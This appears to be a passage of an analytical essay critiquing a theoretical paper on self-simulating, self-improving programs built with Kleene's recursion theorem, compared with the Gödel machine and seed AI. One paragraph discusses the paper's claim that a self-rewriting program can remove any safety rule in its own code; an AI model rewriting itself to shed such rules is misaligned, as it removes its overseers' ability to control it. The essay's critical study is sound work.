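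### A program that simulates itself

Jiang Zhang and colleagues (not the Darwin Gödel Machine group) argue that self-improvement will keep stalling until systems can simulate themselves. They draw on John von Neumann, who held that a machine with too few parts can build only machines simpler than itself, but that one above a critical size can build machines at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine carries a coded description of itself, which it uses twice, like the text in the self-printing sentence. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold.

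Their construction uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Take any procedure f that always finishes and turns the code of one program into the code of another. Some program e then computes the same function as f(e):

φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that two programs give the same output for every input. Zhang and colleagues build f from three steps. It simulates a program for at most T steps, an evaluator V judges the record of the simulation, and a modifier M produces changed code. Kleene's theorem then supplies a program ω for which

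φ_ω ≃ φ_M(V(f_T(ω)))

where f_T is the simulation. Without the limit T, the simulation might never finish and the theorem would not apply.

Zhang and colleagues read the formula as a program that examines and modifies itself. Strictly, it states that ω computes the same function as its modified version, so the modification might make ω faster but could not change its answers. This is easily fixed by having f produce a program that prints the modified code. The theorem then gives a program that prints a modified version of itself. The paper's appendix gets the same result with programs that each contain a body and a description of that body, and that output their successor's code.

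### What the equivalence proof assumes

To compare this program with the Gödel machine, Zhang and colleagues replace the program's main parts. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem. The new modifier is Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and the axioms and utility function also come from the Gödel machine. The researchers treat two systems as equivalent if both start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond to the same inputs in the same way between rewrites.

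With those parts in place, both systems search for the same proofs in the same order and accept the same ones, so they make the same rewrites. This shows that the framework is general enough to contain a Gödel machine. However, a program does not gain the Gödel machine's guarantee just by simulating itself, because the guarantee comes from the proof checker. If the evaluator were a benchmark instead, the framework would describe something closer to a coding agent.

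The definition of equivalence also ignores time, which can affect a Gödel machine's reward. If simulating each step takes ten steps, the list search job takes ten times as long and earns a tenth of the reward, yet the two systems still count as equivalent. When a proof appears partway through a simulated stretch, the program discards the steps that follow it. This is harmless inside a computer, but a robot can't undo a movement it has made. Setting T to 1 avoids the discarded steps but not the slowdown.

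A "completeness" theorem states that a self-simulating program can turn into any other program in a finite number of steps. But by the paper's own definitions, a program's stored evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier returns the code unchanged always stays the same. The proof substitutes a modifier that lists every possible text in turn and an evaluator that accepts them all. It therefore shows only what a program could become with some choice of evaluator and modifier. Zhang and colleagues infer that no safety rule inside a program's code is secure, but the theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that putting a rule in the code does not by itself protect it.

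The paper also appears inconsistent about optimality. According to the discussion, a self-simulating program inevitably gives up global optimality, but the appendix contains a proof that every rewrite by the Gödel machine version is globally optimal. Both claims can be true only if the first applies to programs that judge changes by a limited simulation and the second to programs that judge them by proof. In that case, the version with the guarantee does not rely on self-simulation to judge its rewrites.

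The paper redefines self-understanding as self-simulation and adds Schmidhuber's proof test as a separate part, so it does not join the two approaches. Simulating the job for a million steps could show a program that the list search takes 30% of the time, but not that the search exists to find a concept by name. A seed AI would have to know that purpose before replacing the search with something better.

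### Quasi-introspection

Zhang and colleagues judge current models by four abilities: modelling themselves, simulating themselves, detecting their own errors, and using the results to improve. They find each one partial or unreliable and call the combination "quasi-introspection". They suggest three reasons. A model cannot access its full set of weights, which is far too large to fit in the text it can read at once. A single pass through the network allows only limited computation. A model's reports about itself may repeat patterns from its training text.

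The injection experiments support this description, although they also show that some reports depend on real internal changes. They provide less support for a threshold. The argument that self-improvement requires a built-in self-description excludes any program that receives its own code from outside. A coding agent receives its code this way when it opens its files through the operating system, and it can edit them without carrying a second description. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an agent still leaves its model unchanged, so its self-modification is only partial. This is a fair point about today's agents, but it concerns which parts they can change and does not establish that a lack of self-simulation is what limits them.

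### How much comes from seed AI

Zhang and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with setting out recursive self-improvement under the name "seed AI", citing his 2001 work and the 2007 printing of "Levels of Organization". They take the definition from him and the formal parts of their paper from Kleene, von Neumann and Schmidhuber. Their paper is theoretical, so the citation does not show that seed AI influenced any working system. The builders of several coding agents named them after the Gödel machine rather than seed AI.

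Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. This is closer to Good's machine that designs better machines than to a program that rewrites its own code. The similarity to seed AI is in the work itself, in which a model redesigns code based on what the code is for while people direct the project.

Language models have no purpose-built sense for code and learned to program mainly from large amounts of text, a method Yudkowsky did not propose. In a 2002 paper, he described both neural networks and theorem proving as useful tools but no substitute for a mind. He also complained in that paper that later projects had hardly reused the design ideas in Lenat's EURISKO, as if it were a failed hypothesis rather than a source of useful parts.
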